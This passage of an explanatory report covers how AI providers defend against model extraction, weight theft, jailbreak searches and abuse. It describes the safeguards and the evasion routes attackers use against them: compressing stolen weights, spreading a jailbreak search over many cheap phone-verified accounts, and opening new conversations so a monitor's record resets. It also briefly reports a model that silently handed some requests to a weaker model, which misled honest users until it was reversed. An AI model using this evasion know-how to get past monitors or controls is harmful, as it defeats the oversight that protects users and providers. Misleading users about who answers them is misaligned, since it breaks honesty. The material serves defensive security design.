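None of these restrictions prevents customers from copying the model's abilities. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, then tried to transfer the skill to a copy of the model from before that training. Training the copy on only the top scores transferred 12% of the improvement, training it on complete lists of scores transferred 56%, and training it on written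 solutions, which any customer can request, transferred 96%.

### Make the weight file slow to copy

Slowing an attacker is much more useful when the target is the weight file, because the file is very large and half a copy is of little use. An intruder who controls the server still has to send the file out of the data center, and the provider can limit how fast data leaves.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced what it called preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Its security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic. Anthropic eventually aims to set the limits low enough that it would probably detect a theft before the thief could finish, even if the thief had otherwise taken over much of its systems. Anthropic said that it also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems,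 which improved its ability to detect intruders.

Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the file would take at least 200 days. If the provider has a 1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that it notices nothing for 200 days is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

The thief can improve these odds by compressing the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief can compress weights much further than a provider would, because a provider needs the compressed model to run well immediately, while a thief can repair it later with more training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model at least 16-fold with little loss of quality. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals,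 not on a test of the repaired model. Providers also often compress models two- to fourfold before running them, so a thief would gain less from compressing them further.

The same calculation with 16-fold compression shows what the provider would have to do in response:

| Data to send | Daily limit | Chance of detection per day | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
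| 2,000 GB | 10 GB | 1% | 200 | 13% |
| 125 GB | 10 GB | 1% | 12.5 | 88% |
| 125 GB | 1 GB | 1% | 125 | 28% |
| 125 GB | 10 GB | 15% | 12.5 | 13% |

To offset the compression, the provider would have to cut the limit to about 0.6 gigabytes a day or become about 15 times as likely to notice the theft each day. Assuming a constant daily chance of detection is crude, because a thief who sends less per day is presumably harder to notice. But the table shows that a provider should base its limit on how small a thief could compress the file, not on the file's size on the provider's disks.

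### Leave room for ordinary answers

A data center that serves customers also has to send them answers. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 10 gigabytes would be enough for roughly 330,000 users. A service with 100 million users would send out about 3 terabytes of text a day, more than the 2-terabyte file. A single limit on total traffic would therefore give a very large service little protection.

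The provider can instead restrict the content and destination of outgoing data. If every message leaving the servers must answer a customer's request, a thief has to hide the weights in answers sent to accounts they control. With 10,000 accounts each receiving 30 kilobytes per day, the thief could extract at most 300 megabytes a day. Even after 16-fold compression, extracting the weights would take more than a year, and much longer if the answers also had to look like normal text. Images, audio and video can hold far more hidden data, so a provider that adds them to a service should recalculate its limits.

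*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends this rule of one outgoing message per incoming request, along with checks that the messages are what the model would really have produced and identity checks on the customers who receive them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Text compresses very well, so a provider that compresses its answers before sending them can set a lower limit without delaying its customers.

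These checks run in software, which an intruder may be able to switch off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for the most heavily protected AI systems, therefore calls for hardware that physically cannot send data faster than a set rate. This limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. The standard acknowledges that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the protected area. It suggests keeping data-heavy systems inside that area so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.

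Brown and colleagues tested several other defenses and preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner recognize a stolen copy. The watermark takes few resources and is fairly robust, but it only helps after the theft and can't stop anyone from using the stolen model.

### What a stolen copy does to the other defenses

A provider has no more control over a stolen model than over one that users have downloaded. In Anthropic's words, whoever holds it can use it "without deployment protections", and they can query and reset it without limits or monitoring. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) says that leaked weights make it easier, among other things, to find inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, draw out dangerous capabilities and extract confidential training data.

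The thief also needs fewer attempts, because having the weights often lets them calculate a prompt's chance of success directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of answers. A thief who retrains the model to comply does not need to search for a jailbreak.

The thief could also use the copy to prepare attacks on the hosted service. An attentive provider would notice a search of 100,000 queries on its own service, but if the thief ran the search on the copy, the provider would see only the finished attack. The thief could not use the copy to check whether the attack also got past the provider's separate classifiers, unless they had stolen those too. It therefore makes sense to store the classifiers apart from the model, under different access controls.

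An attacker cannot do any of this with just the last layer recovered in 2024. Removing the API settings that expose that layer is cheap, so a provider with a limited budget should do that and spend most of the rest on protecting the weight file. If the weights are stolen, the provider can replace its classifiers and move customers to a newly trained model, which makes attacks prepared on the stolen copy less reliable.

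## Set rate limits and penalties for flagged requests

A provider can hide token scores, but it has to return answers, which are what someone searching for a jailbreak wants. It can still limit how many attempts each attacker gets. A rate limit caps every customer's requests, while penalties apply only to accounts that collect too many flags. Both work per account, so an attacker who can easily open another account can get around them.

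### How a rate limit works

Anthropic's API uses a method called the token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The tokens in this case are credits, not pieces of words. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most B credits and gains r credits per second until it is full. A request uses up one credit, and when the bucket is empty, the service rejects requests until new credits arrive. In t seconds, a customer can therefore send at most

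B + r × t

requests. If B is 60 and r is 1, a customer can send 60 requests at once and then one per second, which comes to 120 in the first minute and 3,660 in the first hour. A counter that returns to zero every minute would be simpler, but customers could send one minute's allowance just before the change and another just after it.

The size of the bucket matters to the provider's servers, which have to cope with sudden bursts. An attacker with weeks to spare cares only about the refill rate. Providers usually combine several limits. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, as well as spending per month, and applies these limits to the whole organisation so that creating more keys doesn't help. With a daily limit, the most an attacker can send is

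total attempts = daily limit × accounts × days

With a limit of 1,000 a day, ten accounts could make 300,000 attempts in 30 days.

### What ordinary limits allow

Commercial limits are much higher than that. Anthropic's Start tier, the lowest of its standard tiers, allows 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2. Customers will often reach the token limits first. If each request used 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, one customer could send 1,000 requests a minute, or 1.44 million a day. New customers may start with lower limits, which rise as they build up a history.

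In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute defeated a leading safety classifier with about 660,000 automated queries, according to its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. It used accounts that were exempt from bans. The queries cost about $330 in total, or a twentieth of a cent each, so price was no barrier. That total would fit under the Start tier's spending cap of $500 a month, although queries to the newest models may cost more. At 1,000 requests a minute, 660,000 queries would take 11 hours.

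With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 660 days, but 100 accounts would need less than a week. The limit would also keep many honest customers from working. A coding agent sends a new request at almost every step, so a busy developer could use more than 1,000 a day. The provider needs a penalty that falls mainly on suspicious requests.

### Make flagged requests cost more

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed measuring an attack by

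cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

The base cost is the money or time an attacker spends on each query. The cost of a flag comes from the provider's response, such as slowing down, suspending or banning the account. Earlier research mostly counted total queries, which makes sense only if a flagged query is no worse for the attacker than any other.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran six tests of existing attacks on image classifiers, in which the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries. The share may be different for attacks on language models, so this calculation assumes that the classifier flags half of the queries and that the provider closes an account after 50 flags. Each account then lasts for 100 queries, and the attacker needs 6,600 accounts to send 660,000 queries. The daily limit of 1,000 queries no longer matters, because every account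 reaches its fiftieth flag on its first day.

The number of accounts needed is the total number of queries, multiplied by the share flagged and divided by the flags allowed per account. Small changes in the rule can make a large difference:

| Assumed rule and share flagged | Queries per account | Accounts needed for 660,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Close after 50 flags, half of queries flagged | 100 | 6,600 |
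| Close after 10 flags, half flagged | 20 | 33,000 |
| Close after 50 flags, one query in ten flagged | 500 | 1,320 |
| Close a week after the fiftieth flag, half flagged, 1,000 queries a day until then | 7,100 | 93 |
| Close a week after the fiftieth flag, half flagged, 10 queries a day during that week | 170 | 3,883 |

Delaying the ban by a week removes almost all of its effect. But reviewing an account takes time, and banning without review leads to more mistakes. A provider can get most of the benefit of an immediate ban by slowing the account as soon as it reaches the threshold and then reviewing it.

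The third row shows that the attacker needs far fewer accounts if the classifier misses most of their requests, because missed requests draw no penalty. Penalties also do little against the account networks that companies use to copy a model's behaviour, because these networks can ask harmless questions, which the classifier won't flag.

Penalties are also weak against short attacks. The tree search that Mehrotra and colleagues ran against GPT-4 needed 28.8 queries per goal on average, so it would usually finish before an account reached 50 flags. Even an attacker who needs 200 attempts, all of them flagged, could make them with four accounts. Closing accounts after 50 flags is therefore a good defense against a long search for a universal jailbreak, but it barely hinders someone who wants one answer from a model with an ordinary weakness.

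### Start with a delay

Providers use a range of penalties because, if they could only ban users, they would have to either ban people on weak evidence or do nothing. The mildest penalty OpenAI lists is holding back an answer while it runs additional checks. If the answer passes, the user sees it a little later than usual.

In June 2026, OpenAI could run these checks on everything an account sent to certain models if the account had sent many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity. The checks stopped after a while unless the account sent more such requests. OpenAI also planned to share the account's status between ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, so that users could not avoid the checks by switching products.

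If each check takes ten seconds, 330,000 flagged queries add 38 days for an attacker who sends one query at a time, but only about nine hours for one who spreads them over 100 accounts. Delays are therefore a weak penalty by themselves. But an honest user loses only seconds to a false flag, so the provider can impose delays long before it has enough evidence for a ban.

The next steps are usually a warning and then a temporary loss of access. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar sequence for the Gemini API. Google first emails the customer to ask about their use, and may then limit or suspend access. It closes accounts only as a last resort for serious violations.

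### The price of another account

Once a provider closes accounts reliably, each flag costs the attacker roughly the price of a new account divided by the number of flags allowed per account. If a new account costs $5 and is allowed 50 flags, each flag costs ten cents, which is 200 times the cost of a query in AISI's test.

Many online services check new accounts by sending a code to a phone number, and illegal or semi-legal vendors sell the means to pass these checks. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table applies three of them to the 6,600 accounts, along with an assumed price of $100 for an account that requires somebody's identity document:

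| Price of one account | Cost of 6,600 accounts | Cost of each flag |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (phone check, UK) | $660 | 0.2 cents |
| $0.26 (phone check, US) | $1,716 | 0.5 cents |
| $4.93 (phone check, Japan) | $32,538 | 10 cents |
| $100 (assumed) | $660,000 | $2 |

With British phone numbers, the bans would only triple the attacker's bill, from $330 to $990. The researchers attribute the high price in Japan to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo ID. But an attacker can usually pick the country, so the protection is limited by the price of the cheapest phone numbers the provider accepts.

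These are averages over more than 500 platforms, and accounts with an AI provider may cost more. Fake verifications also often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At a 21% success rate, a $0.26 verification costs $1.24 per working account. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms block many of the cheap virtual ones. A provider can therefore raise the price for attackers by refusing virtual numbers, but this would also exclude legitimate users who have no other phone.

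OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says a customer must pass a phone check to create a first API key, but generally not to open a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* says one number can be used for this check up to three times. An attacker who kept control of the numbers would therefore need 2,200 of them to verify 6,600 accounts.

### Payment checks and waiting periods

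A provider can also require a payment card or a deposit. In the example, each account sends 100 queries before the ban and uses only about five cents' worth of service. If every new customer had to pay $5 in advance and lost it when banned, the 6,600 accounts would cost the attacker $33,000. The provider would have to refund customers who win an appeal. Requiring a card or deposit would shut out people without a suitable card, including many students and people in poorer countries, and would end anonymous use for most other customers.

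Free credits have the opposite effect. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a service that resold access to Anthropic's models at 5% to 15% of the official price. Its operators advertised that they kept prices low by collecting accounts with sign-up bonuses, such as the $100 in credits that Amazon's cloud gives new customers. If the bonus is worth more than the cost of faking an account, each new account earns the attacker money. Providers can avoid this by granting credits only after a customer has passed a stronger check or built up some history.

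Okta also found more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service from 251 internet addresses. That is about 420 attempts per address, so even a generous cap per address would have stopped most of them. More careful operators route their traffic through home internet connections, which a provider can't block without also blocking ordinary households. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, because it hasn't seen them in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells this kind of product, and passkeys may be missing from fraud partly because few services require them at sign-up.

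Waiting periods don't require honest users to give up any privacy. Anthropic, for example, starts new customers on low limits, which it describes as part of its protection against fraud. But a low daily limit would barely slow an attacker who needs only 100 queries from each account. The attacker can also open all 6,600 accounts on the same day, so a 30-day wait delays the whole attack by 30 days, however many accounts it uses. The wait works better if customers also have to spend money to earn a higher limit. At $20 of ordinary use per account, the 6,600 accounts would cost $132,000.

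Attackers can also buy accounts that someone else has aged or verified. *SecuritySnack*, a review of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, describes one site that offered Google Ads accounts with elevated trust for £5 to £300 and another that sold TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's identity check. Similar markets exist for AI accounts, though neither of these sites sold them. A provider can reduce the value of a bought account by checking it again when its location, payment method or pattern of use suddenly changes.

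### Ask for identification

Identity checks make it even harder to get many accounts because a person has only one face and a few valid documents. In *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks for a government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie, and allows each person to verify only one account or organisation. An attacker who wanted 6,600 verified accounts would have to recruit or impersonate 6,600 people. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI used to let each ID verify a new organisation every 90 days, or about four a year.

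ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that every control American AI companies have added, including live face checks, has led to a business that helps people get around it. Such checks are still useful if they make an account cost more than the attack is worth to the attacker, which is a realistic aim against someone with $1,000 but not against a government.

Identity checks also intrude on privacy the most. A company called Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic, which can look at them when it needs to, for example during an appeal. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who a customer is and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and not for training. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that the data include a template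 of the customer's face, which some American states' privacy laws may treat as biometric information. If the template is stolen, customers can't change their face as they would a password. A developer in the OpenAI thread worried about what would happen to such data if the verification company went bankrupt or was hacked.

Some honest people will fail the identity check. OpenAI rejects expired documents and digital driving licences, and accepts documents only from supported countries. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, another thread on its forum, a customer's verification failed and support staff could neither reset it nor allow a second attempt. The customer kept access to the models already available, so the mistake was much less serious than a ban would have been. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form.

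A provider could spare most customers an ID check by requiring it only after an account has collected, for example, ten flags. Anthropic told reporters that its requirement applies to a small subset of users whose accounts it has flagged for possible violations. However, an attacker can abandon each account when the request for ID arrives. In the example, each account would last 20 queries, and the attacker would need 33,000 accounts that had passed only a phone check. At $0.26 each, these would cost $8,580, compared with $660,000 for 6,600 accounts that needed an ID from the start. A late check thus works about as well against attackers as a ban after ten flags, but it lets honest users prove who they are and keep their accounts.

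### Give heavy users a separate route

Penalizing customers after a fixed number of flags is unfair to those who send many requests. The newer Anthropic classifier that Cunningham and colleagues described flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests a day would collect 50 flags in 100 days, while a company that sends 100,000 a day would collect 50 in one day. If the provider counts only the past week, the first customer averages 3.5 flags and avoids the penalty, but the company averages 350. The provider therefore has to adjust the threshold for the customer's volume or count flags separately for each of the company's users. It can't rely only on the share of requests flagged, because an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless requests.

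Neither correction helps people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Suppose a security tester sends 200 requests a day and the classifier flags 10% of them. The tester would reach 50 flags on the third day. A looser threshold for everyone would save the tester's account but give attackers more attempts.

Vetted access solves this by applying different rules to customers the provider has checked. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models can do to verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It sets its classifiers to refuse fewer requests from approved customers. Applicants must provide more identification and details of their professional work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these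 measures won't prevent all misuse.

These accounts are worth much more to attackers than ordinary ones because their filters are weaker. OpenAI limits the damage from a takeover by tying each approval to a particular person or organisation, project, model and product. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers of GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model for security work, must also list the internet addresses they will use before they send any requests. A stolen key alone therefore isn't enough to use the model from an unlisted address.

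The programme's main drawback is for people who do legitimate work but can't easily prove it, such as independent researchers, students and staff of small firms. They face the stricter general rules, while attackers may have more time and money to prepare a convincing application. A provider can reduce the problem by accepting several kinds of evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported security flaws, and by deciding on applications quickly.

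### Wrongful bans and appeals

Bans are now common. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. For the same months a year earlier, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. Anthropic mentions a wider range of grounds for bans in the newer report, including use from unsupported countries. The two totals may therefore not be comparable, and many of the bans were probably unrelated to jailbreaks.

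About 11% of appeals against Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 succeeded, compared with about 3% in each half of 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become better at correcting them. The total number of wrongful bans is unclear because only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. That estimate is probably far too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the true number is presumably higher than the 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. A provider could estimate it by having staff review a random sample of unappealed bans.

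Reading appeals takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals would have occupied about 66 full-time staff for the six months. A provider that saves this time by rejecting appeals automatically loses its best source of information about its own errors. It could instead use software for the obvious cases, such as accounts from a large batch of fake sign-ups, and have people review the rest.

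A ban can shut down a company that has built its product on the model, which is a good reason to send safety identifiers. These let OpenAI suspend a single user of its cybersecurity models after warnings and a human review. OpenAI warns that its system may occasionally flag legitimate security work, and customers who can't wait for the seven-day suspension to end can contact support.

Permanent blocks are harder to correct. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an individual user's identifier after blocking it for a serious violation. The company serving that user could presumably restore a wrongly blocked customer by issuing a new identifier, but a banned attacker could return the same way, and OpenAI asks companies to prevent this. Until the provider can reverse such a block, it should probably require stronger evidence for one than for a suspension.

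### What an error message should reveal

An honest customer needs to know why a request failed and what to do about it, but every detail may also help an attacker. For ordinary rate limits, the risk is small. Anthropic's error message identifies the limit the customer exceeded and usually gives the number of seconds to wait, and each response includes the remaining allowance. An attacker can use this information to stay just below the limit, but could find the limit by trial and error anyway. Without it, honest programs would keep retrying and waste capacity.

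Deciding what to tell users about blocked content is more difficult. Microsoft tells customers which category of harm triggered its filter, which helps an honest developer find the problem and tells an attacker only which filter to work on. The provider should withhold the classifier's score, its threshold and the words that raised the score. An attacker who could see the score would know when a change had brought a request slightly closer to passing, which a plain refusal hides.

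Some providers have tried to reveal even less. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the model's safety document that a less capable model would silently handle some requests related to advanced AI development. A silent switch leaves an attacker unsure whether an attempt was blocked or got a poor answer, but it also misleads honest users, who may rely on the poor answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that researchers objected and that Anthropic apologised within days. The company promised to show users every switch and to return a reason for each refusal on the API.

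OpenAI still shows its notices but now explains less about what triggers them. The July version of its help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the account-wide checks. It still says that a notice doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation, and lists what to send to support after a mistaken block, including the request's ID and a short description of the task. The ID lets staff find the right record without the customer resending confidential material.

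An attacker can learn from a warning that an account is close to being banned, but an attacker with thousands of accounts can find the threshold anyway by losing a few of them. An honest user with only one account can't, and a warning may give them a chance to explain the flagged requests before the ban takes effect. A provider could also delay the ban so that the attacker can't tell which request caused it, but it should slow the account in the meantime, because the attacker could otherwise send thousands more queries.

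## Decide how much each monitor sees: one request, one conversation or one account

A monitor can only find patterns in the data it receives. A classifier that reads one request at a time will miss a harmful plan split over 20 requests, and a monitor that follows one conversation starts over when the user opens another. A monitor's span is the set of requests it considers together. A wider span catches more, but the provider has to store more data about its customers, and some kinds of false alarm become more common.

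### Monitors with and without a record

Let x_t be the t-th request, together with its answer if there is one yet. A stateless monitor computes its verdict from x_t alone:

verdict = C(x_t)

A stateful monitor also uses a stored record S of what came before, and then updates it:

verdict = C(x_t, S_{t−1}), then S_t = U(x_t, S_{t−1})

U is the rule for updating the record. The record could be a count of flags, a running risk score or a copy of every request so far. The span determines which requests share a record. A conversation monitor starts an empty record for each conversation, while an account monitor keeps one record per account.

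A stateless monitor can still read a whole conversation if the request contains the transcript, but the customer can edit that transcript, unlike S.

| Span | What it catches | What it misses | What it stores | How fast it must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Openly harmful requests and answers | Repeated tries, and plans made of harmless-looking steps | Nothing once the answer is finished | Before the answer reaches the user |
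| One conversation | Requests that become harmful in context | Anything spread over several conversations | A score, and a mark on conversations it has ended | Before the next answer |
| One account | Repeated tries, and steps spread over days | Attackers who use several accounts | Flags, scores or copies of requests, for days or weeks | Within minutes if the attempts are automated |

An account monitor can be slower than a classifier, but not by much. An ordinary API account can reach 1,000 requests a minute, so a monitor that runs once an hour lets up to 60,000 requests through between checks.

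### One request: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of monitoring one request at a time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the list allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers made more examples by translating and rewording these and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. They then trained the classifiers on the full set along with a large pool of harmless text. When a new danger appears, the provider can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

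The answer classifier in the original pair had to work while the model was still writing, because users expect to see an answer as it is written. After every token, it estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful, and the service stopped the answer once the estimate passed a threshold. Even a short delay in stopping an answer matters. During testing, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that fault.

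With classifiers that detect chemical weapons content, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and cost 23.7% more to run.

The later system from Cunningham and colleagues reduced both figures, mainly by screening all traffic with a probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A single odd token could cause a false alarm, so the system uses a moving average of the probe's scores, which requires storing only one number between tokens. When the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with roughly equal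 weight. The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared about 99 of every 100. The probe can therefore be oversensitive without annoying many users. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1%.

However accurate such a classifier is, it treats the 10,000th attempt the same as the first. It also isn't designed to block a harmful plan in which every step is allowed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into such a plan.

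### One conversation: Conf-Guard

Per-instance monitoring follows one conversation, or one running copy of a model, at a time. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) presents a monitor of this kind with a statistical guarantee. After each turn, the monitor scores the conversation so far, and a low score indicates a likely jailbreak. If the score falls to a set threshold, the service withholds the latest answer and ends the conversation.

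To choose the threshold, the provider needs n malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the jailbreak succeeded. To stop a share γ of future attacks in time, it picks the most lenient threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1) × γ of these conversations in time. With 60 conversations and a target of 95%, this comes to 57.95, so the threshold must stop 58, one more than 95% of 60, to allow for the small sample. With only 15 conversations, the threshold would have to stop 15.2 of them, which is impossible, so the monitor would have to end every conversation at the start.

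Zhang and colleagues proved that this rule stops a new malicious conversation in time with probability at least γ, provided the conversation comes from the same mix of attackers as the original n. The proof holds for any score, but a poor score makes the monitor end many harmless conversations too. When the researchers tested attack strategies missing from the original set, the rule still met the target in most but not all cases.

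Conf-Guard did better than existing classifiers on five of six data sets when all were set to end 5% of harmless conversations by mistake. Attacks written by another model still produced a jailbreak in 3.8% of conversations with GPT-5 and 10.1% of those with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompts from human red-teamers were harder to stop and succeeded in 19.8% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A public service with a 5% error rate would wrongly end 50,000 of every million harmless conversations, which is far too many. The 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's classifiers is per exchange, so it is not directly comparable with this per-conversation rate. If false flags were independent, a harmless conversation with 20 exchanges would have about a 1% chance of being flagged at least once.

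Conf-Guard can use the whole conversation, but most of the scores in these tests depended only on the latest turn. Giving earlier turns to Llama Guard 3, an open-weight classifier from Meta, made attacks succeed more often on five of the six data sets. On the GPT-5 conversations, the success rate rose from 22% to 43%. Harmless early turns may dilute the evidence in the last one. A provider should test whether its classifier does better with a longer context before paying for one.

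The guarantee also covers only one conversation. If each conversation has an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who starts 20 has a 64% chance of getting past it at least once.

### What a reset erases

Suppose every flagged request adds one point to a record. The conversation monitor ends a conversation at three points, and the account monitor raises an alarm at ten. An attacker sends two flagged requests in each conversation and then opens a new one.

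| After conversation | Points in the conversation record | Points in the account record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 (alarm) |

The conversation monitor would never act, even after 1,000 conversations, because each reset gives it an empty record. Lowering its limit to one point would end each conversation at the first flag, but the attacker could still open another. The account record keeps growing in either case.

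Ten flags on one account are also much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of requests at random, a harmless account with 1,000 requests would average half a flag and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting ten. In practice, false flags cluster on people such as security testers, so the account record should include what the flagged requests were about. A reviewer can then tell steady professional work from repeated attempts at one forbidden goal.

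OpenAI already combines evidence in this way. Its system card describes "safety context", a safeguard that brings together safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. OpenAI has also expanded the context its monitors read for users it considers high-risk. Reserving the widest monitoring for a few accounts saves computing power and intrudes less on everyone else, but it relies on monitors that use less computing power to pick out the right accounts.

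An account monitor works best against attackers who need a lot of help. OpenAI expects someone trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated troubleshooting over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defense.

### How account-level detection began

Researchers first developed account-level detection for image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture with a change that people barely notice. With black-box access, finding the right change usually means sending thousands of slightly different versions. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for that series of similar images instead of trying to recognise each altered picture.

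Chen and colleagues' monitor used a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers, chosen so that similar images got similar numbers, and stored them by account. It then measured the average distance between each new image and the 50 most similar ones in the account's history. If the distance was too small, the provider would cancel the account. Chen and colleagues set the minimum distance so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

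Two standard attacks needed 14,720 and 325,200 queries on average and triggered 288 and 6,377 detections, or one for every 51 queries. This is the fastest possible rate for a monitor that needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The researchers' most effective attack on their own monitor still triggered 97 detections on average, so the attacker would have needed about 97 accounts. Storing the images from a customer who sent 1,800 a minute for 100 hours would have taken 5.5 gigabytes, which cost $0.14 a month at the time.

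But at 26 cents for each American phone check, 97 accounts would cost the attacker only about $25.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing images from all customers. It rounds off each image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping strips and hashes each strip into a short code that is very hard to reverse. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 match those of any earlier image, the service rejects the new one. Blacklight doesn't ban anyone, so an honest customer loses only one request to a false alarm.

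Blacklight detected every standard attack in tests on four image tasks, usually within two to seven queries, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. One slow type of attack took 19 to 48 queries to detect. Li and colleagues could compare Blacklight with Chen and colleagues' monitor on only one data set. Blacklight flagged between 69% and nearly 100% of the attack queries there, depending on the attack, while Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged less than 2%.

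The figure is low because the earlier design clears its history after each detection and then needs 50 more images before it can flag another, so it can flag at most one query in 51. That is enough if the attacker loses an account they can't easily replace each time they are detected. When attackers carried on after each detection, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the earlier design, while none succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries.

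### Detection against false alarms

Adaptive attackers later defeated both designs, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026). A defender can respond by lowering how similar images must be before they are flagged, but this also flags more harmless images.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved an upper limit on what such a monitor can detect. Let f be the chance that two harmless queries are similar enough to trigger it. Then

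detection rate ≤ probability that the attacker's change is smaller than R × M / (1 − f)

M is the average distance between two harmless queries. R describes how much the monitor's encoding distorts distances, and equals 1 if the encoding preserves their proportions. Allowing more false alarms raises f and therefore the limit, but f has to be tiny in any usable monitor, so the limit depends mostly on the other quantities. The limit is low when harmless queries resemble one another, or when the attacker can vary the queries widely.

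Hooda and colleagues also tested Blacklight and a similar monitor on up to a million images. Every increase in detection brought more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's changes got larger.

A wider span makes false matches more likely, because each new query has more old ones to match. With N stored queries and independent matches, the chance of at least one false match is

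1 − (1 − f)^N

If f, the chance that a harmless query falsely matches any one other query, is one in a million, then a harmless query compared with 1,000 others from the same account has a 0.1% chance of a false match. Compared with 100,000 queries from all accounts, it has a 9.5% chance. A monitor that compares queries across all accounts therefore needs a much stricter definition of similarity, or further evidence.

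Lee and colleagues looked for such evidence in the classifier's answers. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames, so a monitor that checks only similarity can flag them as an attack. But an attacker chooses each image based on the previous answers, so the answers follow a pattern over time that the camera's frames should not produce. By checking for this pattern as well as similarity, their monitor detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier design. A 6% rate is still too high for automatic bans, but it could be low enough to select accounts for closer checks.

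### Why text is harder

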